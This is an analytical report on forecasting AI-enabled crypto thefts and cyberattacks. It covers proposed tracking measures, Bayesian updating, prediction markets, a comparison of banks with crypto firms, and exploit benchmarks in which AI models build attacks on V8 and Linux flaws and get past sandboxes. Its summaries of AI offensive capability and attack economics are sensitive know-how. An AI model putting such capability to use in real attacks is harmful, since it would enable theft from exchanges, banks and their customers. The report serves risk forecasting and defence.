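AI-enabled scams appeared first and have almost certainly had the most victims. Nobody has published the share of scam losses that involved AI, so it is unclear whether they also rank first by money lost. TRM Labs identified $35 billion in scams in 2025. If AI enabled more than about 18% of that, AI-enabled scams took more than the Binance theft.

The early-warning argument is mainly about break-ins, though, and for those alone each measure gives a different answer:

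| Measure | First among all harms | First among break-ins | Evidence for the break-in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | People deceived by scammers | Companies and public bodies | Strong |
| Number of incidents | People deceived by scammers | Probably small smart contracts | Weak |
| Money | Scam victims or large crypto firms | Exchanges, bridges and trading platforms | Weak |

The 2025 campaigns against companies and public bodies came before any crypto theft for which there is even fair evidence that the thief used AI.

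Thefts from old code ran about 50 above the 2025 pace in the first half of 2026. If AI caused that increase, small contracts have probably had more separate AI-enabled break-ins than companies. If ordinary scanning or copycats caused it, companies have had more. Companies are also far ahead in the number of organisations affected, because one break-in at a software supplier exposed thousands of its customers.

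Measured by money, crypto is well ahead. Drift and KelpDAO account for $577 million, and including Binance raises the total to about $6.9 billion. But the evidence that the thieves themselves used AI is weak in all three cases, and the cases with strong evidence involve much smaller sums. The 2025 extortion campaign, for example, would have brought in $8.5 million if each of the 17 victims had paid $500,000.

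The dates are the strongest evidence against the rich-target view. AI-enabled attacks on companies appeared before AI-enabled crypto thefts, even though crypto thefts become public much faster. The one strong counterargument is that AI use is easier to prove in the company cases, because Anthropic could read what the attackers asked its models to do, while nobody has a comparable record for the thieves who were robbing smart contracts in 2025.

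## What should a forecaster track?

Proof that AI enabled a crypto theft usually comes late, if at all. A forecaster can instead track quantities that AI ought to change, such as the cost of finding a flaw or the size of a typical theft, and check whether they move as the long-tail view or the rich-target view predicts.

The table defines eight such measures. A weak point is a single component, such as a signing service, verifier or contract, whose failure is enough to lose the money behind it. The timing column compares each measure with total crypto thefts.

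| Measure | Formula | Data, and how often it updates | Timing | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed value | For each weak point, the smaller of the balance it controls and the hourly transfer limit × hours until someone stops a theft | Ledgers and published settings, daily | Leads, for size but not date | Coin prices rise |
| Search cost | Cost of a test search ÷ profitable flaws found | Researchers' repeated searches, quarterly | Leads | Too few finds |
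| Small-theft size | Median and tenth-percentile loss among code exploits | One tracker's list, monthly | Coincident | The tracker starts listing smaller thefts |
| Old-code rate | Thefts through flaws over a year old ÷ year-old contracts worth robbing | Ledgers and one tracker's list, quarterly | Coincident | Copycats reuse one flaw |
| Early-attack rate | Contracts robbed within 30 days of launch ÷ contracts launched | Ledgers and one tracker's list, monthly | Coincident | Many launches copy one flawed template |
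| Counts by type | Code exploits, and infrastructure compromises over $10 million, counted separately | One tracker's list, quarterly | Coincident | The forecaster changes tracker |
| Share kept | 1 − (funds blocked or returned within 30 days ÷ funds stolen) | Ledgers and freeze announcements, after each large theft | Lags | The victim held an unusual mix of coins |
| Bounty price | Reward paid for a critical flaw ÷ value at risk | Published bounty terms and payments, quarterly | May lead | Firms cut budgets when coin prices fall |

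### What one break-in could take

Exposed value is the amount a single compromise could take before someone stops it, which often differs from a wallet's balance. If one signing service controls $6 billion and will send any amount at once, a compromise exposes all $6 billion. If the service refuses to send more than $50 million an hour, and staff would stop a theft within two hours, the same compromise exposes $100 million. The limit only helps if staff notice the theft in time. Sky Mavis took six days to notice the Ronin theft, and at $50 million an hour the thieves would have needed less than 13 hours to take what they stole.

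Outsiders can calculate part of this from public records. The ledger shows how much a contract holds, and often who can change its settings and how quickly. Before the Drift theft, anyone could have seen that two approvals were enough to change the platform's settings with no delay. But outsiders can't see how an exchange's signing systems work. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reports that TRM Labs traced the stolen money across ten blockchains. An analyst who treated the hot wallets on each blockchain as separate risks would have badly underestimated how much one break-in could reach.

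Blockaid, quoted in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026), found that very large code exploits concentrate on Ethereum, while attackers on Solana go after the people and devices that sign transactions. A watchlist that covers only smart contracts would miss most of the danger on Solana.

### What a search costs

Xiao and colleagues measured a search cost of $1,738 per flaw, but they found only two flaws. Because the relative error of a count is roughly one over its square root, estimating the cost to within about 20% would take around 25 finds. At the same rate of success, that means searching some 35,600 contracts for about $43,000. Finding enough suitable contracts would be harder than funding the search, since only 2,849 passed the researchers' filters. Dropping the requirement that at least $1,000 be available for trading would have raised that number to 23,500,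 but most of the added contracts would hold too little money to be worth attacking. A repeat search would probably have to combine contracts from several blockchains or several half-year periods.

Forecasters should also run an older model alongside the newest one. If both get cheaper, prices are falling. If only the newest finds more flaws, models are becoming more skilled and can now find flaws that earlier searches missed.

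A lower search cost shows that thieves could profit, but not that they have started to. The long-tail view predicts more specifically that the amounts taken in the smallest thefts will fall towards the search cost after a delay, as criminals catch up with what researchers can do.

### Small thefts and old code

The smallest theft on a tracker's list mostly reflects the tracker's minimum size for inclusion. The tenth percentile, the size that a tenth of thefts fall below, is less sensitive to one odd entry, though it still moves if that minimum changes.

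The median is also imprecise. TRM Labs' figures for the first half of 2026 show a median of $219,000 across 207 thefts and a mean 21 times as large. If theft sizes follow a lognormal distribution with that ratio, the margin of error for the median runs from about $140,000 to $340,000. The median would have to fall by almost half from one half-year to the next before chance became an unlikely explanation.

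The average age of exploited code is a poor indicator because AI could push it either way. Easier searches of old contracts would raise the average, and faster attacks on new contracts would lower it. If both happened at once, the average might not change, so the table has a separate rate for each.

The early-attack rate also avoids a bias in measuring the time from deployment to attack. Any contract that launched last month and has already been robbed was robbed within a month, so looking at recent thefts from recent contracts will make attackers seem to be getting faster even if they aren't. The early-attack rate counts only attacks in the first 30 days after launch, for every month's launches, so it treats old and new contracts alike.

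### Counting thefts by type

The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* counts 185 incidents in the first four months of 2026, or 46 a month. TRM Labs counts 207 in six months, or about 35 a month. A forecaster who switched from the second list to the first would see the monthly count rise by about a third even if the rate of thefts had not changed.

Large thefts are so rare that an increase takes a long time to detect. Suppose crypto firms normally suffer four thefts of over $100 million a year, and AI doubles the rate. Even without AI, eight or more would happen by chance in about one year out of 20, so it would take a full year of doubled thefts before chance became an unlikely explanation. Lowering the threshold to $10 million would include more cases and make an increase detectable sooner, but it would also include more thefts by ordinary criminals.

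Failed attempts would be even better to track, because a well-guarded exchange faces many more of them than successful thefts. Binance has published a count of failed attempts for 2026, but a forecaster needs counts from several exchanges over several years. Each firm currently decides what to classify as a threat and whether to publish the number.

### What thieves keep, and what finders earn

The share of stolen funds that thieves keep matters because it changes what every theft is worth to them. If it fell from 90% to 55%, the break-even value of a theft would rise by 64%, and some attacks that AI had made profitable would stop paying. TRM Labs runs a network of more than 70 members, including exchanges, that share thieves' wallet addresses, and says this cuts response times from days to minutes. If the network works, the share kept will fall for reasons unrelated to how thieves break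 in.

The share thieves keep also depends on which coins the victim held. The day after the Binance theft, IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026) reported an estimate that $2.4 billion of the stolen money was in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze. In a much smaller theft from a wallet of the betting site Polymarket, helpers froze $164,000 of $573,200, according to The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon* (2026). The Polymarket thieves could therefore keep up to 71% of what they took, compared with at most 55% for the Binance thieves.

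Bounty prices are the hardest of the eight measures to interpret. If AI makes flaws easier to find, more people will report them and the price of a simple flaw should fall. But owners who fear AI may offer more, and either effect could be larger. A firm may also cut rewards because its own coin has lost half its value. Bounty prices are therefore most useful when tracked alongside the number of valid reports. A falling price suggests that flaws have become easier to find if reports are rising, or that the budget has shrunk if reports are falling too.

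### What each case predicts

| Measure | AI opens the long tail | AI improves attacks on rich targets | Neither | Do the cases differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed value | Little effect | Little effect until firms reduce it | Follows deposits and coin prices | No |
| Search cost | Falls, and smaller thefts follow | May fall | May fall, but thefts don't follow | Only alongside theft data |
| Small-theft size | Falls | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Yes |
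| Old-code rate | Rises, through unrelated flaws | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Yes |
| Early-attack rate | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Yes |
| Number of code exploits | Rises faster than the number of contracts | Hardly changes | Rises only with the number of contracts | Yes |
| Number of large infrastructure compromises | Hardly changes | Rises | Hardly changes | Yes |
| Share kept | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No |
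| Bounty price | Falls for simple flaws, with more reports | Rises at the richest firms | Follows budgets and coin prices | Weakly |

Four of the five measures that distinguish the two cases detect only attacks on the long tail of smaller targets. Only one detects attacks on rich targets, and it takes the longest to produce a result. A forecaster will therefore probably see evidence for the long-tail case first, even if AI is helping both kinds of attacker equally.

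A forecaster should track exposed value because it is the only measure in the set that shows how much could be stolen at most. It can't show whether attackers are using AI.

In the first half of 2026, the available evidence mostly favoured the long-tail case. TRM Labs counted a record 123 thefts in the second quarter, after a record first quarter, and thieves exploited more year-old contracts than before. However, CertiK's total count did not rise, and all of these figures come from trackers' lists, so they contain the trackers' errors.

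### From a reading to a forecast

Bayes' rule applies to a reading just as it does to the sophistication of an attack. Take a forecaster who gives a 30% probability that AI is opening the long tail. The odds are the probability divided by its complement, 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Then the old-code rate rises sharply, which the forecaster judges twice as likely if AI is at work as if it isn't. The odds double to 0.86, and converting back gives:

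0.86 ÷ (1 + 0.86) = 46%

The factor of two is the likelihood ratio, and estimating it takes most of the effort. The forecaster might judge that such a rise would occur in 60% of half-years when AI is contributing to attacks and 30% of those when it is not. The forecaster can estimate the 30% by counting how often the rate rose that much before 2022, but there is no comparable record for the 60%.

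One substitute is to ask experts in a structured way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has them estimate each quantity, such as the chance that an attack succeeds, at several levels of AI capability. The experts give a best guess and a confidence interval, discuss their reasons with experienced forecasters, and then revise their estimates. The same group estimates every quantity in a model because the answers depend on one another. This is expensive, and the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used human experts for only one of its nine scenarios and language models simulating experts for the rest.

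A probability that AI is at work is still not a forecast of thefts. Suppose the chance of more than 250 code exploits in the next half-year is 70% if AI is opening the long tail and 20% if it isn't. The forecast is an average of the two, weighted by the probability of each case:

before the reading: 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 20% = 35%

after the reading: 0.46 × 70% + 0.54 × 20% = 43%

The reading doubled the odds that AI was involved but raised the forecast by only eight points. Forecasters who report that doubling as the change in their forecast will sound far more alarmed than their evidence justifies.

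### When three readings are one

A tracker that got better at finding small, obscure thefts would change the old-code rate, the number of code exploits and the size of small thefts without any change in the thieves, so these three readings aren't independent even once we know whether AI is at work. If each moved as the long-tail view predicts and had a likelihood ratio of about two on its own, multiplying the ratios would give about eight and wrongly raise the 30% probability to 77%.

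A hypothetical example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose that in any half-year there is a 30% chance that the tracker's coverage improves, which moves all three measures. If coverage doesn't improve, each measure moves independently, with a probability of 60% if AI is at work and 10% if it isn't.

- One measure moves with a probability of 72% if AI is at work and 37% if it isn't. The ratio is just under two, and the probability rises from 30% to about 45%.
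- All three measures move with a probability of 45% if AI is at work and 30% if it isn't. The ratio is 1.5, and the probability rises from 30% to only 39%.

The forecaster should be less confident after seeing all three move than after seeing one, because better coverage would move all three together. Multiplying the three ratios would have given 76%.

Checking the shared cause is more useful than adding measures. If a fresh search of the old ledgers proved that coverage hadn't improved, each movement in this example would have a likelihood ratio of six, and the three together would raise the probability to 99%. Real cases would never be so clear, since copycats or a boom in new contracts could also link the three. A safer rule is to group measures by where their data come from and give each group one likelihood ratio. The three tracker measures form one group, the test searches a second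 and bounty payments a third. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that estimates of AI's contribution to cybercrime will stay uncertain even after the fact and will need several kinds of evidence.

### Bets on crypto thefts

Polymarket lets people bet on whether an event will happen. A contract pays $1 if it does, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%.

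Polymarket's *Another crypto hack over $100M by ___?* (2026) opened on 20 April 2026, two days after the KelpDAO theft. It asked whether any crypto project or exchange would lose $100 million or more in a hack by a given date. At one point in the following weeks, traders put the chance at 62% by the end of September and 78% by the end of December. By 18 May the September figure was 70%, according to Orrery's *Another crypto hack over $100m by September 30?* (2026), a page that records Polymarket prices. The Bitget theft in September met the terms of both the September and December questions.

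The other set, Polymarket's *Total crypto hack value in 2026?* (2026), covered how much thieves would take during the year, as counted by the data site DefiLlama. The price for a total above $4 billion was 26 cents in late April (Orrery, *Over $3.5B crypto hack value in 2026?*) and 13 cents in May (Orrery, *Over $4B crypto hack value in 2026?*). Later, but before the Binance thieves took more than $4 billion in one night, it was under one cent, with odds of 47% for a total above $2 billion and 9% for one above $3 billion.

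These prices are poor evidence of what anyone believed. In late April, the contract for a total above $2.5 billion cost 57 cents and the one for a total above $2 billion cost 50, even though any total above $2.5 billion is also above $2 billion. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell the $3.5 billion contract was 86 cents. Trading on the $4 billion question before the theft totaled $1,133. Trading on the September question about a $100 million hack totaled $845 by mid-May, and two days earlier its price had swung by about 25 cents within single hours. Orrery's *Another crypto hack over $100m by June 30?* (2026) shows the June version falling 13 points in a day on $323 of trading.

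An older question, on whether a $100 million hack would happen between 3 November 2025 and the end of 2026, attracted more money. According to the data site Struct, 328 traders staked $459,000 on it. The Drift theft settled it on 1 April.

Someone who knew a theft was coming could in principle reveal it by betting on it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked at bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. These bets won 14% of the time across Polymarket but 25% of the time on political questions, where a few people often know the answer in advance. Thieves are unlikely to place such bets in markets this small. Even if $1,000 had bought 100,000 of the $4 billion contracts at one cent each, the winnings would have been $100,000, too little to justify the risk for someone about to steal $6.3 billion. Polymarket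 is also a crypto target. Srinivasan (2026), in *Polymarket, Binance face major security incidents as crypto losses mount*, reports a separate breach there at about the time of the Binance theft.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

Forecasters have mostly given low probabilities to disasters caused by AI-enabled attacks, and so far they have been right. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked 67 people whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The final forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, 84 people gave about a 1% chance that an AI cyberattack would cause an infrastructure disaster of over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025. That didn't happen either.

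The RAND rules show how much a question's resolution can depend on its wording. A loss of $1 million counted as disruption, financial services counted as infrastructure, and a credible report calling the attack "AI-assisted" was enough to establish AI use. While the question was open, Drift and KelpDAO each lost more than $280 million to theft. TRM Labs blamed both thefts on North Korea and inferred that AI had helped. The question still resolved No, presumably because the judges didn't consider DeFi platforms to be any country's critical infrastructure. Under a slightly different definition, it could have resolved Yes, and the 4% forecast would have been badly wrong.

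Three forecasters on Metaculus gave a 19% chance to a large-scale cyberattack in 2025 in which generative AI played an important causal role. That November, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign, which qualifies only if an attack on 30 organisations with few successes counts as large-scale. The question of whether OpenAI would rate one of its models a medium or higher risk for cybersecurity by the end of 2025 was easier to resolve because it had a precise threshold. It resolved Yes.

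| Question | Source | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crypto hack of at least $100 million by 30 September 2026 | Orrery | 70% on 18 May | Yes (Bitget) |
| The same by 31 December 2026 | Polymarket | 78% in spring | Yes (Bitget, then Binance) |
| Crypto hacks of over $4 billion in 2026 | Polymarket | 26% in April, later under 1% | Yes (Binance alone) |
| A state's AI-enabled attack disrupts a G20 country's infrastructure before July 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 4% | No |
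| An AI cyberattack causes an infrastructure disaster of over $1 billion before 2025 | Metaculus | 1% | No |

Expert surveys cover a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts) and the public in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it comes, will happen by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance by that date. Cyberattacks were among the causes they mentioned most often. The Binance theft was about a sixteenth of the damage threshold.

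The same survey asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. The $6 billion gap between the 2026 forecasts is slightly less than the Binance theft. If the FBI total includes that theft, a forecaster could easily mistake a single theft for evidence of rapid AI progress.

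The FBI has also started to count complaints that mention AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. The count is published annually, several months after the year ends, and covers only one year to date, so it will confirm a trend long after other measures have shown it.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed security experts and forecasters in 2025 on how likely it was that a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. They gave one estimate as things stood and another assuming that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build the most dangerous kind of exploit. The median probability roughly tripled under that assumption. The starting figures are out of date because the survey came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos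 models, but the tripling is useful for interpreting a worm if one appears. Such a worm would be roughly three times as likely if the ability had spread, so its appearance would be evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about three, that it had.

### Would any of this have warned of the Binance theft?

None of the published probabilities would have given early warning of a theft 63 times the $100 million threshold. The questions using that threshold implied that another large theft was likely, as it had been for years. A 70% chance over the four and a half months from 18 May works out at about 3.3 such thefts a year, which is a reasonable estimate of the normal rate.

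The price of under one cent for a total above $4 billion was too low, but a careful forecaster wouldn't have gone much higher. When traders set it, thieves had taken about $1.5 billion, so passing $4 billion required roughly another $2.5 billion. There was one crypto theft of $1.5 billion or more between the start of 2020 and October 2026, or about 0.15 a year. With the power-law exponent of 1.33 that Elem and Talmon estimated, thefts above $2.5 billion should be half as common. That gives a probability of about 4% over six months or 2% over three. Because the rate is based on a single event, the six-month figure could reasonably be anywhere from 0.1% to almost 20%.

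The best written warnings came in July. Blockaid forecast that North Korean hackers would keep using LinkedIn to deceive people who sign transactions, seeing "no structural reason for it to stop". TRM Labs wrote that the conditions behind the record losses of 2025 remained in place, and that a lower total for the first half of 2026 did not mean attackers were weaker. Both were right about the kind of attack, but neither named a target, a size or a date. Blockaid also expected several thefts in the second half of the year in which criminals turned victims' AI agents against them. The misuse of Binance's internal AI tools partly fits that forecast, although the attackers already controlled an employee's computer.

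Among the eight measures, only exposed value would have helped. An analyst who added up Binance's known hot wallets would have seen billions of dollars that thieves might reach in one operation, and could have put the worst case far above the Bybit theft. But the total would have been much the same months earlier, when nothing happened. Exposed value could therefore have given Binance a reason to keep less money within reach, but not given a forecaster a reason to expect a theft in October. The Bitget theft, a month before Binance's, was a better-timed warning, since Bitget blamed hackers from the same country, but it suggested a risk to large exchanges in general rather than to Binance in particular.

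A forecaster worried about the wider financial system should track insolvencies separately from thefts, because a record theft does not necessarily bring down its victim. Customers had withdrawn a net $4.72 billion from Binance by 2 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026), but outflows were already slowing and the exchange replaced the stolen assets. Orrery's *Major CEX insolvent in 2026?* records a Polymarket question on whether one of five large exchanges, including Binance, would become insolvent during the year.

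### Gaming the measures

Firms that are judged by a measure have a reason to improve the number without improving their security. Exposed value is easy to disguise. An exchange could split $6 billion among ten wallets, so that outsiders see ten exposures of $600 million even though one signing service controls them all. Firms can also distort the share kept by announcing that funds have been "secured" when an issuer has only frozen them.

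Binance published figures on crime at the exchange to support its claim that it had cleaned up, but tracing firms objected that the figures left out important categories. According to ICIJ, Chainalysis said that it "did not conduct the analysis" and that Binance's data didn't appear to cover all the illicit activity Chainalysis tracks.

Public ledgers make it hard to hide a large theft completely, but a smaller firm could still describe the loss as a planned transfer, or cover it without telling anyone. If more firms do this, the number of reported small thefts will fall and the median reported loss will rise, which would look like evidence against the long-tail view. Several of the companies that track thefts also sell security services, which gives them an incentive to overcount. This is a reason to prefer counts that outsiders can reproduce from the ledger.

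AI developers hold the most useful data. They can see how many people ask their models to search contracts for flaws, how many accounts they ban for it and whether those numbers are rising. According to *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), companies' safety frameworks usually look for single attacks that cause great harm, whereas cybercrime causes harm through many small ones. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks developers to assess whether their models enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and the paper argues that this could cover AI that multiplies small attacks. If regulators read it that way, developers might have to report misuse counts regularly, though each company would still decide what counts as misuse.

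### Could publishing help attackers?

Publishing exposed value by name would be dangerous, because a ranked list of the weakest holders would spare attackers the search for viable targets that Herley describes. Attackers can already see that a contract holds $300 million, but it takes them more work to learn that a single verifier guards it, and they can't easily learn which exchange keeps billions behind one service.

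Xiao and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they released their benchmark. They argued that attackers have strong financial reasons to build such tools anyway, so publication mainly helps defenders test their own code. This is convincing for contracts that thieves have already robbed, but much weaker for a list of live targets, where a thief needs only one entry to be right and the owners may need months to fix a weakness.

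A forecaster can publish most of what is useful without naming the targets. It could report the number of weak points that each expose more than $1 billion, the total they expose, and the share of that total behind the largest ten. These figures would show whether the risk is growing, and publishing them a quarter late would make them less useful to thieves. Because there are so few billion-dollar targets, even a total could reveal one. If the total fell by $2 billion in the quarter when one exchange announced a new signing system, readers could work out what the old system had exposed. Rounding the totals heavily would make this harder.

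A forecaster should report flawed contracts privately to their owners, but Xiao and colleagues found that some contracts have no owner who responds. The forecaster could then contact SEAL, a security group with which Xiao's team had begun to arrange a rescue of the money in one flawed contract.

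## Would a warning from crypto carry over to banks and other targets?

All eight measures cover crypto thefts. They are useful as an early warning for banks or hospitals only if harm there follows a similar course somewhat later, which depends partly on how similar the targets are.

### How the targets differ

| | Crypto | Banks | Companies open to ransom | Public infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
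| Prize for one success | Up to $6.3 billion so far | $81 million at Bangladesh Bank in 2016, $133 million at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa in 2026 | Whatever the victim agrees to pay | Often no money at all |
| Visibility of value | Anyone can read a contract's balance | Balances are private, but everyone knows which banks are large | Revenue is often public, willingness to pay is not | Importance is obvious but hard to price |
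| Reversibility of transfers | Final, though issuers can freeze some coins | Banks can block many transfers and reverse some | A ransom paid in crypto is final | Operators can restore a service but not undo the harm |
| Oversight | Fragmented | Supervisors test large banks' defences | Varies by industry | Varies by country |
| Speed of fixing flaws | Owners often can't change a running contract | Slow, because banks must test changes | Varies with size and skill | Often slow, because services must keep running |

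Banks are slow to fix flaws even under close supervision. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, gives several reasons in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Banks have to keep services running and test each change. They also depend on suppliers, on open-source projects with few staff, and on old systems not designed with security in mind. Hurrying is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more, nearly as much as the Binance theft.

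Reversibility probably matters most to a thief, and the best illustration is a bank theft from 2016.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank, which kept money on deposit with the New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank. According to Fortune (2016), the hackers tried to take $951 million of it. They sent payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers.

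According to Bentley (2016), in *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*, the New York Fed first rejected all 35 orders, which lacked the names of the banks that would receive the money. The thieves corrected the orders and sent them again the same day. The Fed then stopped 30 of them for a sanctions check, and only later judged them possibly fraudulent. It paid the other five, worth $101 million. One of these, a $20 million payment meant for a foundation in Sri Lanka, was reversed because the thieves had misspelled "foundation".

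The remaining $81 million went to the Philippines and disappeared into casinos. The thieves got away with 8.5% of what they had tried to take. Philippine authorities later returned about $15 million, according to The Daily Observer, a Bangladeshi newspaper. BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025) reports a court order to seize the full amount from the Philippine bank, more than nine years after the theft. Reversal worked well only for money that had not yet reached the thieves' accounts.

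The defence was partly luck. Any current chatbot would have corrected the misspelling, and the thieves would then have kept $101 million. That is still less than 11% of what they tried to steal, because the sanctions check stopped most of the money and did not depend on the thieves' English. Software could also have flagged the payments that got through, since they went to individuals, which was rare for this central bank, and some of the names appeared on the orders that the Fed had blocked.

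At Binance, the thieves could keep at most 55% of what they took. If a thief expects to keep only 8.5%, and the cost and chance of success are the same, the break-even value is about 6.5 times as high. This comparison is rough because it uses one crypto theft and one bank theft, but it suggests banks would see less theft than crypto firms even if AI made both equally easy to break into.

Cheaper hacking would not remove that difference. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, puts the computing cost of a complete attack with Claude Mythos Preview at $5,000 to $10,000. Other leading models cost about a fifth as much, and the cheapest cost $50 to $100. At $10,000 an attempt, a one-in-8,000 chance of stealing $81 million would cover the computing cost on average. The remaining obstacles are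 getting into the bank and moving the money somewhere it won't be recovered.

Crypto makes it easier for bank thieves to keep what they steal. The thieves who robbed Crédit Mutuel Arkéa converted the money into crypto, which put it out of reach of any bank that might have reversed the transfer. If more bank thieves can do this quickly, banks will become more like crypto exchanges as targets.

### North Korea's interest in banks

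North Korea's hackers were robbing banks before most of their large crypto thefts. The US Justice Department accused them of trying to steal more than $1.2 billion from banks in several countries between 2015 and 2019 by sending fraudulent SWIFT messages. The Bangladesh attempt would account for about four-fifths of that. DW notes that the amount they took is unclear because victims halted or reversed some of the thefts.

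CrowdStrike now expects more attacks on banks and other financial firms. Its 2026 report, as described by Gerut, covers April 2025 to March 2026 and ranks North Korea as the most common state-sponsored intruder at financial firms, including consumer banks. Financial services rose from the sixth most targeted sector in the first quarter of 2025 to the fourth a year later. Break-ins by human attackers at financial institutions grew 43% worldwide over two years.

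In late 2025, one North Korea-linked group tripled its pace and approached at least 21 crypto and financial technology firms in two months. It used the same kind of fake recruiters and infected coding tests as the DMM and Binance thieves. CrowdStrike found that the group had used AI to create fake people and video-meeting settings from images of real executives and offices. This finding is better evidence of AI use than an attack's style, but it doesn't show whether AI was used in the Binance theft, which the FBI attributed to TraderTraitor.

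The figures measure attempts and break-ins, not money stolen, and come from a company that sells protection against such attacks. The "financial firms" category also includes crypto companies, and ordinary banks have been adding crypto services. Some of the apparent shift to banks may therefore be attackers still pursuing crypto.

If hackers go wherever pays best, better security at exchanges could push them towards banks, and a *fall* in crypto thefts would come before a rise in bank thefts. If better tools help them everywhere at once, both kinds of theft would rise together and crypto thefts would give no warning. For crypto thefts to rise first and bank thefts later, the better tools would have to work on crypto before they worked on banks.

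### Do the skills carry over?

Some evidence suggests that AI agents' hacking skills work on crypto sooner than on other targets. Xiao and colleagues argue that exploiting smart contracts and ordinary software takes similar skills, such as following a program's logic and finding errors in how it handles edge cases. They therefore treat the sums that agents steal in SCONE-bench as a lower bound on the economic effect of the agents' wider hacking skills.

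AI that can steal $4.6 million from smart contracts can do at least that much harm, so the amount it can steal is a reasonable lower bound. But that amount doesn't show how much more harm is possible elsewhere, and it can rise while the harm elsewhere stays the same. To test whether a warning from crypto carries over to other targets, researchers would need to measure the same models on other software.

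Two tests published in May 2026 do this. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and many other browsers. For each flaw, a model got the fix and three attempts of up to 300 turns to build an attack from it. The test switched on all the defences that protect V8 in real browsers, including a sandbox meant to stop an attacker who has corrupted the engine's memory from reaching anything else.

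This test checks for 16 abilities, grouped into five steps, while other tests usually report only success or failure. For three of the nine models, the table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached each step.

| Step | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Control memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
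| Get past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Run the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's own agent software, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code. No other publicly available model did so at all. Cheng and colleagues compare running code this way to taking control of a browser tab, so an attacker would still need more to control the whole computer.

Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 each on average. Three runs on each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total, or $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who shows a working attack on any of these flaws, so in theory the work would be profitable.

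*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of software, using 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the agent got an input that triggers it and had two hours to turn that input into an attack that could read a protected file. A second AI system checked that the agent had used the intended flaw and not an easier one, and humans settled disagreements in most of the runs.

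With the main defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers retested those flaws with the defences on, the models succeeded on 45 and 21 respectively. Defences built over decades therefore stopped most of the attacks.

The totals understate what a patient attacker could do. Each agent had one attempt at each flaw, and Mythos Preview was still succeeding on more flaws when the researchers allowed it six hours. It also captured the protected file 69 more times through flaws other than the intended one. But some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and the test doesn't cover Windows or phones.

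Agents' skill on smart contracts only loosely predicts their skill on this other software. The table compares the ExploitGym results with the share of real thieves' takings that agents reproduced in Huang and colleagues' smart contract test.

| Model | Share of real takings from smart contracts | ExploitGym successes, defences off | ExploitGym successes, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 120 | 21 |
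| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 15 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25% | 4 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did almost equally well on smart contracts, but GPT-5.5 exploited 17 times as many flaws in ExploitGym. The gap partly reflects persistence, since Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. Still, a forecast based only on the smart contract scores would have been badly wrong about how the two models compared on ExploitGym.

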